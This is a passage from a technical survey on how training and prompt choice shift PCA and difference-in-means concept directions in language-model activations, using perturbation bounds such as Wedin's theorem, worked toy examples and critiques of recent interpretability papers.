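In *Spectral Principal Paths*, Tian, Lyu and colleagues (2025) apply Wedin's theorem to activations, but compare successive layers of one model instead of successive versions of it. They take M pairs of prompts that differ in one concept, subtract the activations within each pair, and stack the differences in a matrix D, whose first right singular vector is their concept direction. They write the next layer's matrix as the sum of the previous layer's D multiplied by the average Jacobian between the layers, a part that varies from pair to pair, and a higher-order remainder. The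 average Jacobian acts on a different vector for each pair, so its effect doesn't cancel as it does for a weight update.

Their bound on the turn from one layer to the next is

sin θ ≤ σ₁(δ + √η + √ζ)/γ,

where σ₁ belongs to the current layer and γ is the gap at the next. The term δ is the sine of the angle through which the average Jacobian turns the direction, η measures the pair-to-pair fluctuations, and ζ measures the remainder. The theorem assumes that σ₁ is much larger than σ₂, that the fluctuations scatter over many directions instead of adding up in a few, and that the remainder is small.

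The measurements only partly support the first assumption. Across four models with 7 to 30 billion parameters, the average ratio σ₁/σ₂ was between 1.59 and 1.83. At 1.83 the gap is 45 per cent of σ₁, so if σ₁ is similar in both layers, the three terms in the bracket must sum to less than 0.45 for the bound to rule anything out. The average cosine between the directions in adjacent layers ranged from 0.79 to 0.88, which corresponds to turns of 38 to 28 degrees.

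The bound also can't be correct as stated. Doubling every activation changes no angle, but it doubles √η and leaves the rest of the formula unchanged. Shrinking the activations would likewise make the fluctuation term arbitrarily small. The corresponding term in Wedin's theorem is the operator norm of the fluctuation matrix divided by the gap, and that norm can be as large as √(Mη).

In an experiment that is useful for choosing prompts, Tian and colleagues put a long, nearly identical prefix before every sample. The average σ₁/σ₂ fell by 0.23 to 0.50, and the average cosine between adjacent layers fell by 0.06 to 0.09. The prefix also changed the length and content of the prompts, so correlated contexts may not be the only cause. Still, the gap depends on the prompt set as well as the model, so a gap measured on one set shouldn't be combined with a displacement measured on another.

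### Stable weight matrices and unstable activations

Several studies have measured how far fine-tuning rotates the singular vectors of weight matrices. These results don't by themselves show how far activation directions rotate, because the output of a linear layer has the activation matrix ZWᵀ, whose PCA directions depend on both the inputs Z and the weights W.

Suppose W = diag(10, 1), and the centred inputs have singular values 1 and 9 along the same two axes. The outputs then have singular values 10 and 9, so the gap is 9 in the weight matrix but only 1 in the activation matrix. If training adds 0.1 to both off-diagonal entries of W, the singular vectors of W turn by 0.6 degrees, but the first PCA direction of the outputs turns by 21 degrees.

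A change to W can also leave E at zero, however far it turns the singular vectors of W, if it acts only on input directions along which the prompts don't vary. The residual stream sums the outputs of many matrices, so small changes in each can add up to a large one.

The weight-space results mostly suggest stability under full fine-tuning. In *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared pretrained and fine-tuned language and vision models, focusing on the top 30 singular vectors of each weight matrix. The leading vectors stayed closely aligned, with more movement in deeper layers and at lower ranks. This was mainly because the updates were small compared with the original weights. In some matrices, the update's leading singular value was as large as the original's, but the leading vector survived because the update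 pointed along it. Perturbation theory predicts stability in both cases. When they fine-tuned on random labels, however, the singular vectors changed substantially.

*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) measured principal angles between whole subspaces. After supervised fine-tuning, the subspace of the top 384 right singular vectors had turned by less than 1 degree, while that of the top 512 had turned by 13.9 degrees. Wedin's theorem permits such a jump if the gap after the 512th singular value is much smaller than the gap after the 384th. An earlier draft with the same lead author, *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025), reported 25 to 30 degrees for the leading vectors of one matrix. But it computed principal angles between full sets of singular vectors, and such angles are sorted by size, so the first ones don't necessarily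 belong to the leading vectors.

Even these small rotations accompanied changes in behaviour. The models in the later paper learned a card game and gradually lost the ability to play it under altered rules. Restoring the old singular values in the weight matrices had almost no effect on performance, but restoring the old singular vectors changed it considerably. Because the singular values had moved by no more than about 0.005, restoring all the vectors rebuilds nearly the entire old matrix. The test therefore shows that the change lies in the vectors, but not which rotation mattered.

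*Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (2025) reports the opposite pattern for full fine-tuning. The top singular vectors ended up nearly orthogonal to the original ones, while the lower ones stayed aligned. Like the study of the top 30 vectors, it compares vectors at the same position in the ordering, so the method alone doesn't explain the disagreement. But matching by position counts a swap between the first and second vectors as two 90-degree rotations. Without angles between whole subspaces, we can't tell how much of the reported rotation is reordering.

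LoRA changes the weights differently. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) looked for "intruder dimensions", singular vectors of the tuned matrix that have a low cosine with every singular vector of the original. It examined the ten leading vectors of each matrix. In LLaMA2-7B models tuned on code or mathematics, LoRA produced intruders at ranks up to at least 256. Full fine-tuning almost never produced them, and neither did a rank-2,048 LoRA run on mathematics. During training, an intruder's singular value grew, moving it up the ranking, and its direction kept changing.

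An intruder in a weight matrix becomes a new direction in the activations only if the prompts activate it. Some evidence suggests that ordinary text does. When Shuttleworth and colleagues scaled the intruders down after training, the model predicted text like its pretraining data much better and lost little performance on the new task. If an intruder adds more variation to the activations than the k-th PCA direction has, it can push that direction out of the top k, even if the old directions barely move.

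*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) comes closest to linking weight space and activation space. Its training method penalises changes within the block of each weight matrix that connects the leading left and right singular vectors, 768 of each by default. The penalty reduced the rotation of the weights' leading subspaces in three Llama and Qwen models. It also kept the average hidden state on each benchmark closer to the base model's than ordinary fine-tuning did. But PCA subtracts the average hidden state, so this result doesn't show whether the method also stabilises PCA directions.

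### Estimating the displacement from cosines

Researchers often report how similar a prompt's activation is before and after training as a cosine c. If the two vectors have the same length, the law of cosines gives the relative displacement:

‖h̃ − h‖/‖h‖ = √(2 − 2c).

Even a cosine of 0.96 means that the activation has moved by 28 per cent of its length. The table applies the formula to the cosines that Tsatsos measured. The last two columns show what the same relative displacements would mean for the four-prompt toy matrix, which has a gap of 10.

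| Checkpoints | Cosine | Relative displacement | Largest possible ‖E‖ in the toy example | Guaranteed limit on the turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 0.9998 | 2% | 0.8 | 4.9° |
| Distilled, least changed | 0.96 | 28% | 11.2 | none |
| Distilled, most changed | 0.79 | 65% | 25.6 | none |

The fourth column is the relative displacement times 39.5, the Frobenius norm of the uncentred toy matrix. The product is an upper bound on the operator norm because centring never increases the Frobenius norm.

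The toy matrix is unusually favourable, with 80 per cent of its variance in one direction. Suppose instead that the mean accounts for half of the squared length of the activations, and that the first two directions hold 20 and 10 per cent of the variance around the mean. The relative displacement must then stay below about 3 per cent to guarantee that the first direction turns by at most 30 degrees. The reinforcement-learning checkpoints would stay within this limit, and the distilled models would exceed it at least ninefold.

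This calculation is only a rough guide in both directions. With 200 prompts, the operator norm can be as small as about one fourteenth of the Frobenius norm, which happens when the displacement spreads evenly over 200 perpendicular directions. A cosine for each prompt doesn't show whether the prompts moved in the same direction.

If the activations are uncentred, the mean adds a larger error. Suppose the mean activation has length 100 and each prompt deviates from it by a perpendicular vector of length 10. If training replaced every deviation with one of the same length at right angles to the old one, the cosine between the old and new activations would still be 0.99. The activations would have moved by 14 per cent of their length before centring and 141 per cent after it. By the same arithmetic, the 2 per cent displacement of the reinforcement-learning checkpoints could amount to 20 per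 cent of the variation that PCA uses.

A shared shift has the opposite effect. Adding the same perpendicular vector of length 100 to every activation lowers the cosine to 0.71 but leaves the centred displacement at zero. Cosines also don't measure changes in length. If training multiplies every activation by 1.5, every cosine is 1 and no PCA direction turns, but ‖E‖ is half of σ₁. When both sets of activations are available, it is therefore better to centre them and compute ‖E‖ directly.

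### From a tolerated displacement to a number of steps

Let T be the tolerated displacement for a chosen angle limit, for example Δ/3 for 30 degrees. The number of training steps t before ‖E‖ reaches T depends on how ‖E‖ grows. It grows in proportion to t if successive steps push the activations in the same direction, and roughly as √t if the steps point in unrelated directions, like a random walk.

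Suppose a measurement after t₀ steps gives a displacement of E₀. The direction then stays within the limit for at least

- t₀ · T/E₀ steps under linear growth,
- t₀ · (T/E₀)² steps under square-root growth.

For the toy matrix, with a displacement of 0.5 after 100 steps, the results are as follows.

| Angle limit | Tolerated ‖E‖ | Steps, linear growth | Steps, square-root growth |
|---|---|---|---|
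| 10° | 1.5 | 296 | 876 |
| 30° | 3.3 | 667 | 4,444 |
| 45° | 4.1 | 828 | 6,863 |

The time estimate for 30 degrees differs by a factor of almost seven between linear and square-root growth, and one measurement can't distinguish them. A second measurement at step 400 could, since the displacement would be 2 under linear growth and 1 under square-root growth. If displacement grows in proportion to tᵖ, it reaches T at time t₀(T/E₀)^(1/p), so two checkpoints are enough to estimate p and a third can test it. Doubling the gap doubles this time under linear growth and quadruples it under square-root growth.

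One could also bound the turn at each step and add up the bounds. Suppose the gap is 10 and each of 100 steps has a displacement of norm 0.04. If the gap stays at 10 throughout, the per-step bounds add up to 23 degrees, whichever way the steps point. If the steps are independent, ‖E‖ ends up near 0.4 and the bound from the endpoints is 2.4 degrees. If the steps all point the same way, ‖E‖ is 4 and the bound from the endpoints is 42 degrees.

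The sum gives a tighter bound in the second case only because it uses more information about the gap. If the gap is known to be 10 both before and after training, the endpoint bound also falls to about 24 degrees. The endpoint bound is therefore almost as tight as the sum when the steps align and much tighter when they cancel, and it needs two gap measurements instead of a hundred. Adding up steps helps mainly when ‖E‖ approaches or exceeds the gap, where the endpoint bound gives no useful limit on the angle.

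Tian and colleagues face the same choice when they follow a direction through the layers of a model. If the direction is assumed to turn 5.7 degrees per layer, the turns over 32 layers add up to 182 degrees, a bound that rules out no final angle. They argue that a random walk would give only √32 × 5.7, or 32 degrees. But they measured an average cosine of 0.85 between adjacent layers of the 32-layer Llama model, which corresponds to about 32 degrees per layer. At that rate, the random-walk estimate is also far above 90 degrees.

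### Whether anyone can forecast the displacement

None of these calculations is needed for a model that already exists, because anyone who can measure ‖E‖ has the updated model and can compute the exact angle. This is also true when E is estimated from the weight update, since anyone who has the update can run the updated model. The bound is useful only for a model that doesn't exist yet, and only if we can use early checkpoints or similar training runs to forecast how ‖E‖ will grow.

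Instead of forecasting ‖E‖, one could extrapolate the exact angles from the same early checkpoints. Forecasting ‖E‖ produces more false alarms but has two advantages. First, the angle can jump by up to 90 degrees when two singular values cross, without any sign in its earlier values, whereas ‖E‖ changes between checkpoints by no more than the norm of the displacement between them. Second, a single forecast of ‖E‖, combined with the list of gaps, gives a time for every number of directions that a researcher might keep.

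Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko provide some evidence on whether early training predicts later training. They trained a transformer with about 500,000 parameters on four tasks with digit sequences, such as copying and sorting. They then continued training on one task until the model got much worse at another, and returned to the original mixture for 100 steps to recover the lost skill. At each point they computed a task-gradient basis, the few directions in weight space that account for most of the variation in the task's gradients.

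The overlap between this basis and the one at the start of recovery fell from 1 to between 0.12 and 0.17 within 100 steps. With updates confined to the initial basis, the model reached an accuracy of 0.10 on the lost task, compared with 0.30 without the restriction. This drift shows that the gradients at one checkpoint can be a poor guide to the update a hundred steps later. It doesn't show that any PCA direction turned, because the basis describes where the weights are about to move, not where the activations vary.

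With LoRA adapters on GPT-2 and its smaller version DistilGPT-2, the first 10 of 50 recovery steps spanned a subspace containing about 77 per cent of the final weight change, measured by squared length, compared with about 15 per cent for the initial task-gradient basis. If the 50 steps had been equally long and mutually perpendicular, the first 10 would have accounted for 20 per cent. Unless the early steps were much longer than the later ones, the steps probably overlapped substantially in direction, which suggests that the weight change's growth was closer to linear than to a random walk.

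That evidence concerns weights and comes from small models and short recoveries. The nearest result for activations is from the 500,000-parameter model, where weight changes built from the recovery trajectory shifted the activations in nearly the same direction as the full recovery did (cosines of at least 0.94 in every layer before the final normalisation). Neither result covers a run of thousands of steps in which the developer changes the data or the learning rate partway through. After such a change, the growth rate of ‖E‖ has to be estimated again from new checkpoints.

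## When the gap is too small or belongs to the wrong direction

The tolerated displacement is proportional to the gap. The toy matrix has a large gap, half its first singular value, but in language models the directions a researcher cares about often have much smaller gaps. A very wide gap often stabilizes a direction unrelated to the concept.

### Measured activation spectra

An activation spectrum often has a few very large components followed by a long, smooth decay. Researchers fit the decay with a power law, in which the variance along the k-th PCA direction is proportional to k^(−α). *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) reports power laws in the last-token activations of OLMo-2, Pythia and Tülu models. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) gives exponents of about 1.1 to 1.3 for activations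 inside the multilayer perceptrons. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports exponents of about 1.2 to 1.3, which rise with layer depth and fall during training.

These exponents describe variances, so an exponent of 1.2 means that σₖ falls as k^(−0.6). *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) collected activations from all layers of six models, scaled each activation to unit length, and found that the first 30 components held 40 to 90 per cent of the variance. This measurement is rougher but consistent with a power law with exponent 1.2, which over 4,096 coordinates would put 66 per cent of the variance in the first 30 components.

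The largest components often don't follow the power law. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (Quemy, 2026) measured the participation ratio, which is 1 when one direction carries all the variance and d when all d directions share it equally. At the final layer, the ratio was 1.4 for GPT-2 small, where two directions held 90 per cent of the variance, and 113 for Pythia-70m, where it took 309 directions to reach 90 per cent. Qwen2.5-7B had a ratio of 19 at its final layer but 1.02 at a middle one, so the choice of layer can matter as much as the choice of model.

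Fine-tuning also changes the spectrum. In a Llama-based Tülu model, Li and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning and preference training spread the variance over more directions, while reinforcement learning concentrated it again. The bound from Δ and ‖E‖ already accounts for such changes within a single training stage, but a researcher who refits PCA after each stage starts the next stage with a different gap.

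### How quickly the guarantee runs out

Suppose σₖ = 1/k and training displaces the centred activations by 2 per cent of their Frobenius norm, roughly the figure implied by the cosines of the reinforcement-learning checkpoints. In the worst case the displacement has rank one, so its operator norm ‖E‖ equals its Frobenius norm, which is 0.026 with 200 prompts. The last two columns repeat the calculation for the flatter spectrum σₖ = k^(−0.6), where ‖E‖ is 0.039.

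| Directions kept | Gap for 1/k | Limit on the turn | Gap for k^(−0.6) | Limit on the turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 3.1° | 0.340 | 7.5° |
| 2 | 0.167 | 10.5° | 0.142 | 22.4° |
| 3 | 0.083 | 26.3° | 0.082 | 66.9° |
| 4 | 0.050 | none | 0.055 | none |
| 5 | 0.033 | none | 0.039 | none |

The bound still guarantees the first direction, but it no longer guarantees anything about the top-five subspace. With a displacement of 28 per cent, like that of the least-changed distilled model, ‖E‖ is 0.36 for the 1/k spectrum. This is more than half of the first gap, which is the largest, so no direction has a guarantee.

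If a displacement of 2 per cent were spread evenly instead of taking its worst-case form, ‖E‖ would be 14 times smaller, and the top five directions could turn by at most 3.3 degrees. The flatter spectrum is closer to the measured exponents and gives looser limits, mainly because its long tail increases the Frobenius norm without widening the gaps at the top. The displacement is defined as a percentage of that norm, so it increases too.

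### Massive activations and the gap they create

A massive activation is an extremely large value in a few coordinates of the residual stream, usually at the first token. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the norm at the beginning-of-sequence token rises by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in the middle layers. Many attention heads direct most of their attention to this token, which contributes almost nothing to their output, so these heads leave the other positions nearly unchanged.

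One such row is enough to create a wide gap. Suppose an uncentred matrix has one row per token, M is the squared length of the massive row, and R is the sum of the squared lengths of the others. The squared scores along the massive row's direction sum to at least M, so σ₁² is at least M. Since the squares of all the singular values sum to M + R, the squares of the others sum to at most R. If the massive row has length 1,000 and each of 999 others has length 1, σ₁ is at least 1,000 and σ₂ is at most 32. Centring hardly narrows the gap, because the column means contain only a thousandth of the massive row.

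Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested the cause by removing the first layer's multilayer-perceptron output at the beginning-of-sequence token in Llama 3 8B. The token's norm then stayed within a factor of two of the other tokens' norms, and the variance no longer collapsed onto one direction. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that massive activations emerge abruptly in a single layer and keep a stable direction through later layers.

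Massive activations can make a single direction dominate PCA. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that the first component of centred middle-layer activations for Wikipedia text held 99.9 per cent of the variance in Qwen-2.5-7B, 96.9 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and 70.0 per cent in Gemma-2-9B. In the Llama model, the second component can hold at most the remaining 3.1 per cent, so the gap is at least 82 per cent of σ₁. Even a displacement of 28 per cent could then turn the first direction by no more than 32 degrees.

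That guarantee does little to help monitor a concept. Quemy removed the variation along the two dominant directions of GPT-2's final layer, keeping the mean, and the model's predictions did not get worse. Small steps along the top eight PCA directions changed the output distribution by 0.12 nats, compared with 0.56 for random directions and 6.0 for directions chosen for their effect on the output. (A nat is a unit of information, used here to measure how much two distributions differ.) Li and colleagues found something similar in models whose variance was less concentrated. Removing the top ten directions from OLMo-2-7B lowered its accuracy on science questions only from 0.970 to 0.966, while keeping only those ten lowered it to 0.155.

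The model may still depend on the massive activations themselves. Delisle and Tan note that earlier work found that removing the weights that generate them can severely damage a language model. Quemy's test kept the mean in place, so it shows only that the variation along these directions matters little for prediction.

A dominant component can also hide a large change in everything else. Delisle and Tan show this with sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct activations from a large set of learned directions. Their autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but missed 33.0 per cent of the variance outside the first component, so the unexplained share was about 890 times larger there. Displacement scales with the square root of variance, and the square root of 890 is about 30, so a displacement of 2 per cent of the total variation could amount to 60 per cent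 of the variation outside the first component.

Whether this affects a concept direction depends on the rule for choosing tokens. When Delisle and Tan dropped the first position, the first component's share fell from 97 to 3 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, but it fell only to 99.7 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B. A matrix of last-token activations might therefore avoid the problem in the Llama model, but it would also lose the wide gap. A component with 3 per cent of the variance has a singular value of about 17 per cent of the Frobenius norm, and its gap cannot be larger than that. A worst-case displacement of 9 per cent is then enough to make the bound uninformative.

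The first component can also be uninteresting for reasons other than massive activations. In one layer of LLaMA-7B-Chat, *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the first component mainly controlled the format of the response. Without it, the model gave its answer directly, and the content mostly stayed the same.

### Standardising the coordinates

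Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation stops a few large coordinates from dominating PCA. It also produces a different matrix, with different directions and different gaps.

For example, three coordinates might have standard deviations of 100, 2 and 2, where the two small ones have a correlation of 0.8 and are uncorrelated with the large one. Before standardisation, the first PCA direction is (1, 0, 0) and the gap is 97 per cent of σ₁. Afterwards, the first direction is (0, 0.71, 0.71), a combination of the two small coordinates, and the gap is 25 per cent of σ₁. The new direction may be more interesting, but with a 30-degree limit it tolerates a displacement of only 8 per cent of σ₁, down from 32 per cent.

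Standardising also changes the displacement. A shift of 0.1 in a coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.01 becomes a shift of 10, so movement in coordinates that barely varied before can dominate ‖E‖. Both models' activations must be divided by the same numbers, as in Tsatsos's study. If each model is standardised by its own standard deviations, the change of scale becomes part of E, and a coordinate whose variation doubled during training would look unchanged.

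*Functional Subspace* limits the influence of massive tokens in another way, by scaling each row to length one. No single row can then dominate, but the scaling discards the lengths of the activations. The gap, the displacement and the angle must all be computed from data scaled the same way.

### What happens when two singular values cross

In a long, smooth spectrum, many neighbouring singular values are nearly equal. If σₖ falls as k^(−0.6), the 20th and 21st differ by less than 3 per cent, so a small change in how strongly two features vary can reverse their order.

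Suppose a matrix has diagonal entries 10 − t for the topic direction and 9 + t for the harm direction, with 0.05 in both off-diagonal positions and a third, separate singular value of 1. As t rises from 0 to 1, training weakens the topic direction and strengthens the harm direction, so their order reverses.

| t | First two singular values | Angle between the first direction and the topic axis |
|---|---|---|
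| 0 | 10.00, 9.00 | 2.9° |
| 0.4 | 9.61, 9.39 | 13.3° |
| 0.5 | 9.55, 9.45 | 45.0° |
| 0.6 | 9.61, 9.39 | 76.7° |
| 1 | 10.00, 9.00 | 87.1° |

Most of the turn happens between t = 0.4 and t = 0.6, where a displacement of only 0.2 turns the first direction by 63 degrees. The plane of the first two directions doesn't turn. The singular values are the same at the end as at the start, so a researcher who compared only those would miss the swap.

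Because of the off-diagonal entry of 0.05, the singular values come no closer than 0.1, twice that entry, before separating again. The two directions exchange roles as the singular values pass this closest point. Physicists call this an avoided crossing. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (Xu, 2026) uses the same two-by-two calculation for directions of weight updates.

A table of cosines between every old and every new component shows such a swap, because the old first component has a cosine near 1 with the new second one. In the middle of a crossing, at t = 0.5, each new component is an equal mixture of topic and harm, so neither matches an old one, and only the angle between whole subspaces is informative.

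### Why PCA can miss the concept

A direction can have a wide gap and still be the wrong one, because PCA ignores the labels. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) analyses the case in which every positive activation equals its negative partner plus the same vector. The difference in means recovers that vector exactly. But the paired differences are identical, so centring reduces them to zero, as in the toy data. Every gap is then zero, and PCA has no first component.

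If the differences vary slightly, centred PCA returns the direction along which the concept's effect varies most from pair to pair, rather than the vector they share. That direction might reflect prompt length, for example. Flipping the sign of every second difference, as *Representation Engineering* does, avoids the problem. The variance along the shared vector is then its squared length plus the pairs' variation in that direction. If the shared vector is much longer than the pair-to-pair variation, PCA nearly reproduces the difference in means and has a wide gap.

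Im and Li compared four ways of finding a steering vector in Llama-7B-Chat, using two-choice questions about seven behaviours. For refusal, accuracy was 90 per cent with the difference in means, 80 per cent with a classifier, 66 per cent with pooled PCA and 64 per cent with PCA of differences. The difference in means was the most accurate method for all seven behaviours. For corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, the positive and negative activations differed in a direction nearly perpendicular to the one PCA found.

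The paper also proves that the difference in means is the optimal steering vector in the sense that it minimises the average squared distance between shifted negative activations and their positive partners. This doesn't guarantee the best effect on behaviour. Since the paper's PCA of differences has no first component in the ideal case, it evidently centres the differences without alternating their signs. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the version in *Representation Engineering*.

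A concept that accounts for little variance also tends to have the smallest gaps between its singular value and the neighbouring ones. Suppose there are 200 prompts and σₖ falls as k^(−0.6). A concept that holds 0.5 per cent of the variance would be roughly the 27th component. The gap below it would be about 0.15 per cent of the Frobenius norm, over 100 times smaller than the first gap. A worst-case displacement of less than 0.1 per cent of that norm could make the bound uninformative.

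The difference in means for the same concept can still have a guarantee. With two classes of equal size, averaging the displacements gives

sin θ ≤ ‖E‖/(√p ‖H‖_F),

where p is the share of the variance due to the difference between the class means and ‖H‖_F is the Frobenius norm of the centred activations. The formula follows from two facts. The difference between the means has length 2√p ‖H‖_F/√n, and training can change it by at most 2‖E‖/√n. For p = 0.005 and a displacement of 2 per cent, the direction can turn by at most 16 degrees. At 28 per cent this guarantee fails too.

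### The noise floor for a claim of drift

Directions fitted on two samples of prompts differ even when the model is the same. The Davis-Kahan theorem covers this case if E is the difference between the sample and population covariance matrices. A small gap therefore makes a direction sensitive to the choice of prompts as well as to training.

Let λⱼ be the variance along vⱼ. The scores along v₁ and vⱼ are uncorrelated in the population, but in a sample of n prompts with normally distributed activations they have a chance covariance of typical size √(λ₁λⱼ/n). To first order, dividing this covariance by λ₁ − λⱼ gives the angle by which the estimate of v₁ turns towards vⱼ. For the spectrum σₖ = 1/k, the same calculation for the k-th direction, with the squared turns towards all the other directions added up, gives a typical error of about 0.91k/√n radians.

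With 200 prompts, the first direction is about 4 degrees from its population value and the fifth is about 18 degrees from its own. Even without any training, the fifth directions from two independent samples would typically differ by 26 degrees. Reducing that difference to below 5 degrees would take about 5,400 prompts.

Real activations aren't normally distributed, so bootstrapping is a better way to estimate the error. The researcher draws n prompts with replacement from the original n, refits the direction, and records its cosine with the original direction. This is repeated several hundred times. If the typical cosine is 0.95, the direction is uncertain by about 18 degrees, so a turn of 15 degrees between models fitted on different prompts would not be evidence of drift.

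Using the same prompts for both models removes some of the sampling noise in the angle between their PCA directions, because an unusual prompt affects both fits. Each bootstrap resample should then draw one set of prompts, refit PCA for both models on that set, and record the angle between the two directions. The spread of these angles shows how much the measured angle depends on the choice of prompts.

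If the two fits must use different prompts, the researcher can correct for noise using the cosine between two independent fits on the same model. Suppose this cosine is 0.9 for each model, and the cosine between the two models' fitted directions is 0.8. If the errors are independent and perpendicular to the true directions, the corrected cosine is 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, which lowers the estimated rotation from 37 to 27 degrees.

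Differences in means need the same check, especially with few prompts. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computes directions for 11 categories of refusal, using 32 prompts per class. Cosines between categories were typically 0.4 to 0.6, which Joad and colleagues interpret as evidence that the directions are distinct. At that sample size, the sampling error in the difference between the means is about a quarter as long as a prompt's typical deviation from its class mean. If the true difference were no longer than that, two independent fits of the same direction would have a cosine of only about 0.5. To rule this out, Joad and colleagues also fitted directions on separate sets of prompts within a category wherever they had enough data.

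### Gaps and rotation during training

Several studies track a spectral gap through training, but on matrices other than the activation matrix. Xu's matrix holds a moving window of ten updates to all the model's weights, one update per row. Its PCA directions are the main directions in which the weights have recently moved. Xu tracked them in a 51-million-parameter transformer trained on simple stories and in the 124-million-parameter GPT-2.

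The largest ratio between neighbouring singular values averaged 2.17 in the smaller model and 1.73 in GPT-2. In GPT-2, it usually fell between the third and fourth singular values before the training data changed, and between the second and third afterwards. *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* (2026), which precedes Xu's paper, describes the gap rising, plateauing and collapsing in models of the same two sizes.

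Xu reports stability coefficients for GPT-2 of 0.818 for the direction above the gap, 0.234 for the two at the gap and about 0 for the rest. Xu calculates these from the formula 1 − C‖ΔG‖²/gap², with negative values set to zero, rather than by measuring rotation. Here G is the table of inner products between the updates in a window, and C is a constant. The formula gives low scores to directions with small gaps, so the scores aren't evidence that such directions turn more.

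The bound behind the formula also fails for directions in weight space. For example, if three updates of length one point at 0, 60 and 120 degrees and the window holds two at a time, both windows have the same inner products. ΔG is therefore zero and the bound allows no rotation, but the main direction turns from 30 to 90 degrees. Davis-Kahan applied to G limits the rotation of G's own eigenvectors, which describe how the updates in the window combine. Bounding the rotation of directions in weight space requires the change in the updates' covariance matrix.

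The relation between the gap and the model's performance is less circular. The correlation between the gap ratio and the validation loss had an absolute value of 0.66 in GPT-2 and 0.36 in the smaller model. In the smaller model, it rose to 0.67 when Xu compared the gap with the loss five windows earlier, so the gap followed the loss and would not have given an early warning.

Xu also studied grokking, in which a model suddenly generalises long after it has fitted its training data. In small transformers trained on two language tasks, some tests used a weight matrix from the attention module instead of the updates. The ratio of that matrix's first two singular values was between 1.02 and 1.19 when the models began to generalise, and grew to between 6 and about 3,200 by the end of training. In the update matrix, the gap between the second and third singular values shrank by a factor of 33 to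 43 on average before the models began to generalise. One gap can therefore grow while another shrinks in a different matrix of the same model, which is a reason not to use either as a substitute for the gap in the activations.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Hessian based analysis of SGD for Deep Nets*, trained small networks on ten-class classification tasks. They tracked the eigenvalues of the Hessian of the loss and of the second moment of the gradients, along with the principal angles between the leading subspaces of these two matrices. The top ten directions of the two matrices soon aligned almost completely and stayed aligned. But the angles compare the matrices at the same training step, so both subspaces could have turned a long way together without changing the angles.

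## Why fine-tuning does not behave like random noise

Wedin's theorem applies to any change E, random or not, although statistical papers usually call E noise. Its proof assumes nothing about where E came from, so the theorem also holds for fine-tuning. *Random perturbation of low rank matrices* (O'Rourke, Vu and Wang, 2013) states its version "for an arbitrary matrix E". Other results give much smaller bounds on the angle than Wedin's theorem, and some predict the angle itself, but most of them require E to be random, and fine-tuning can violate that assumption.

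### How randomness shrinks the angle

Suppose E is an n × n matrix whose entries are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its operator norm is about 2√n, or 40 for n = 400. For fixed unit vectors u and v, uᵀEv is a sum of n² independent terms uᵢEᵢⱼvⱼ, whose variances add up to 1. So uᵀEv is typically about 1 in magnitude for vectors chosen in advance, and it reaches 40 only for a pair chosen to fit that E. Wedin's bound also covers the case where the singular vectors of H are such a pair, which almost never happens if E is independent of H.

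O'Rourke and colleagues turn this observation into a bound. If H has rank r and E has independent, bounded entries with mean zero, then with high probability

sin θ ≤ C(√r/Δ + ‖E‖/σ₁ + ‖E‖²/(σ₁Δ))

for the first singular vector, provided the gap Δ isn't too small. The constant C depends on the required probability and on the limit on the entries. The first term covers turns towards the other directions along which H varies. It still has the gap in the denominator, but the numerator is √r instead of ‖E‖. The second term covers leakage into all the directions along which H doesn't vary, and there the full singular value σ₁ replaces the gap. *Fast exact recovery of noisy matrix from few entries* (2025) describes this kind of improvement as replacing a noise-to-gap ratio with a noise-to-signal ratio.

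O'Rourke and colleagues simulated a rank-2 matrix with n = 400, σ₁ = 200 and a gap of 8. The classical bound 2‖E‖/Δ is 10, which is uninformative because a sine cannot exceed 1. In the simulation, the sine was at most 0.2 with high probability. The first-order formula accounts for the smaller value. The two terms that couple the first direction to the second are each about 1, which turns the first direction by roughly 0.09 radians. The other 398 directions each contribute about 1/200, or 0.1 in total when added in quadrature. Combining 0.09 and 0.1 the same way gives a sine of about 0.13.

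The more general theorem only requires uᵀEv to be small with high probability for every fixed u and v. A random orthogonal matrix satisfies this even though its entries depend on one another. The difficulty with fine-tuning is that E depends on H. The optimiser computes the weight update from the model's activations, and the update then acts on activations of the same kind.

### When noise hides a direction

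Random noise affects the left and right singular vectors differently. *Rate-Optimal Perturbation Bounds for Singular Subspaces with Applications to High-Dimensional Statistics*, by Cai and Zhang, gives a separate rate for each. For independent noise of variance 1 and a sufficiently strong signal, the error is of order √d/σₖ for the right vectors and √n/σₖ for the left ones, where n is the number of prompts. PCA directions are the right vectors, so they are less stable when d is larger than n, as it usually is by a wide margin. With 200 prompts and d = 4,096, the rate for the right vectors is about 4.5 times the rate for the left ones.

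Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, calculated the angles themselves in the limit of large matrices. Suppose H has a single nonzero singular value σ₁, and each entry of E is an independent normal variable with variance 1. Write c = n/d, with n no larger than d, and s = σ₁/√d. For s above c^(1/4), their formulas are

cos²θ = 1 − (c + s²)/(s²(s² + 1)) for the right vector,

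cos²θ = 1 − c(1 + s²)/(s²(s² + c)) for the left vector.

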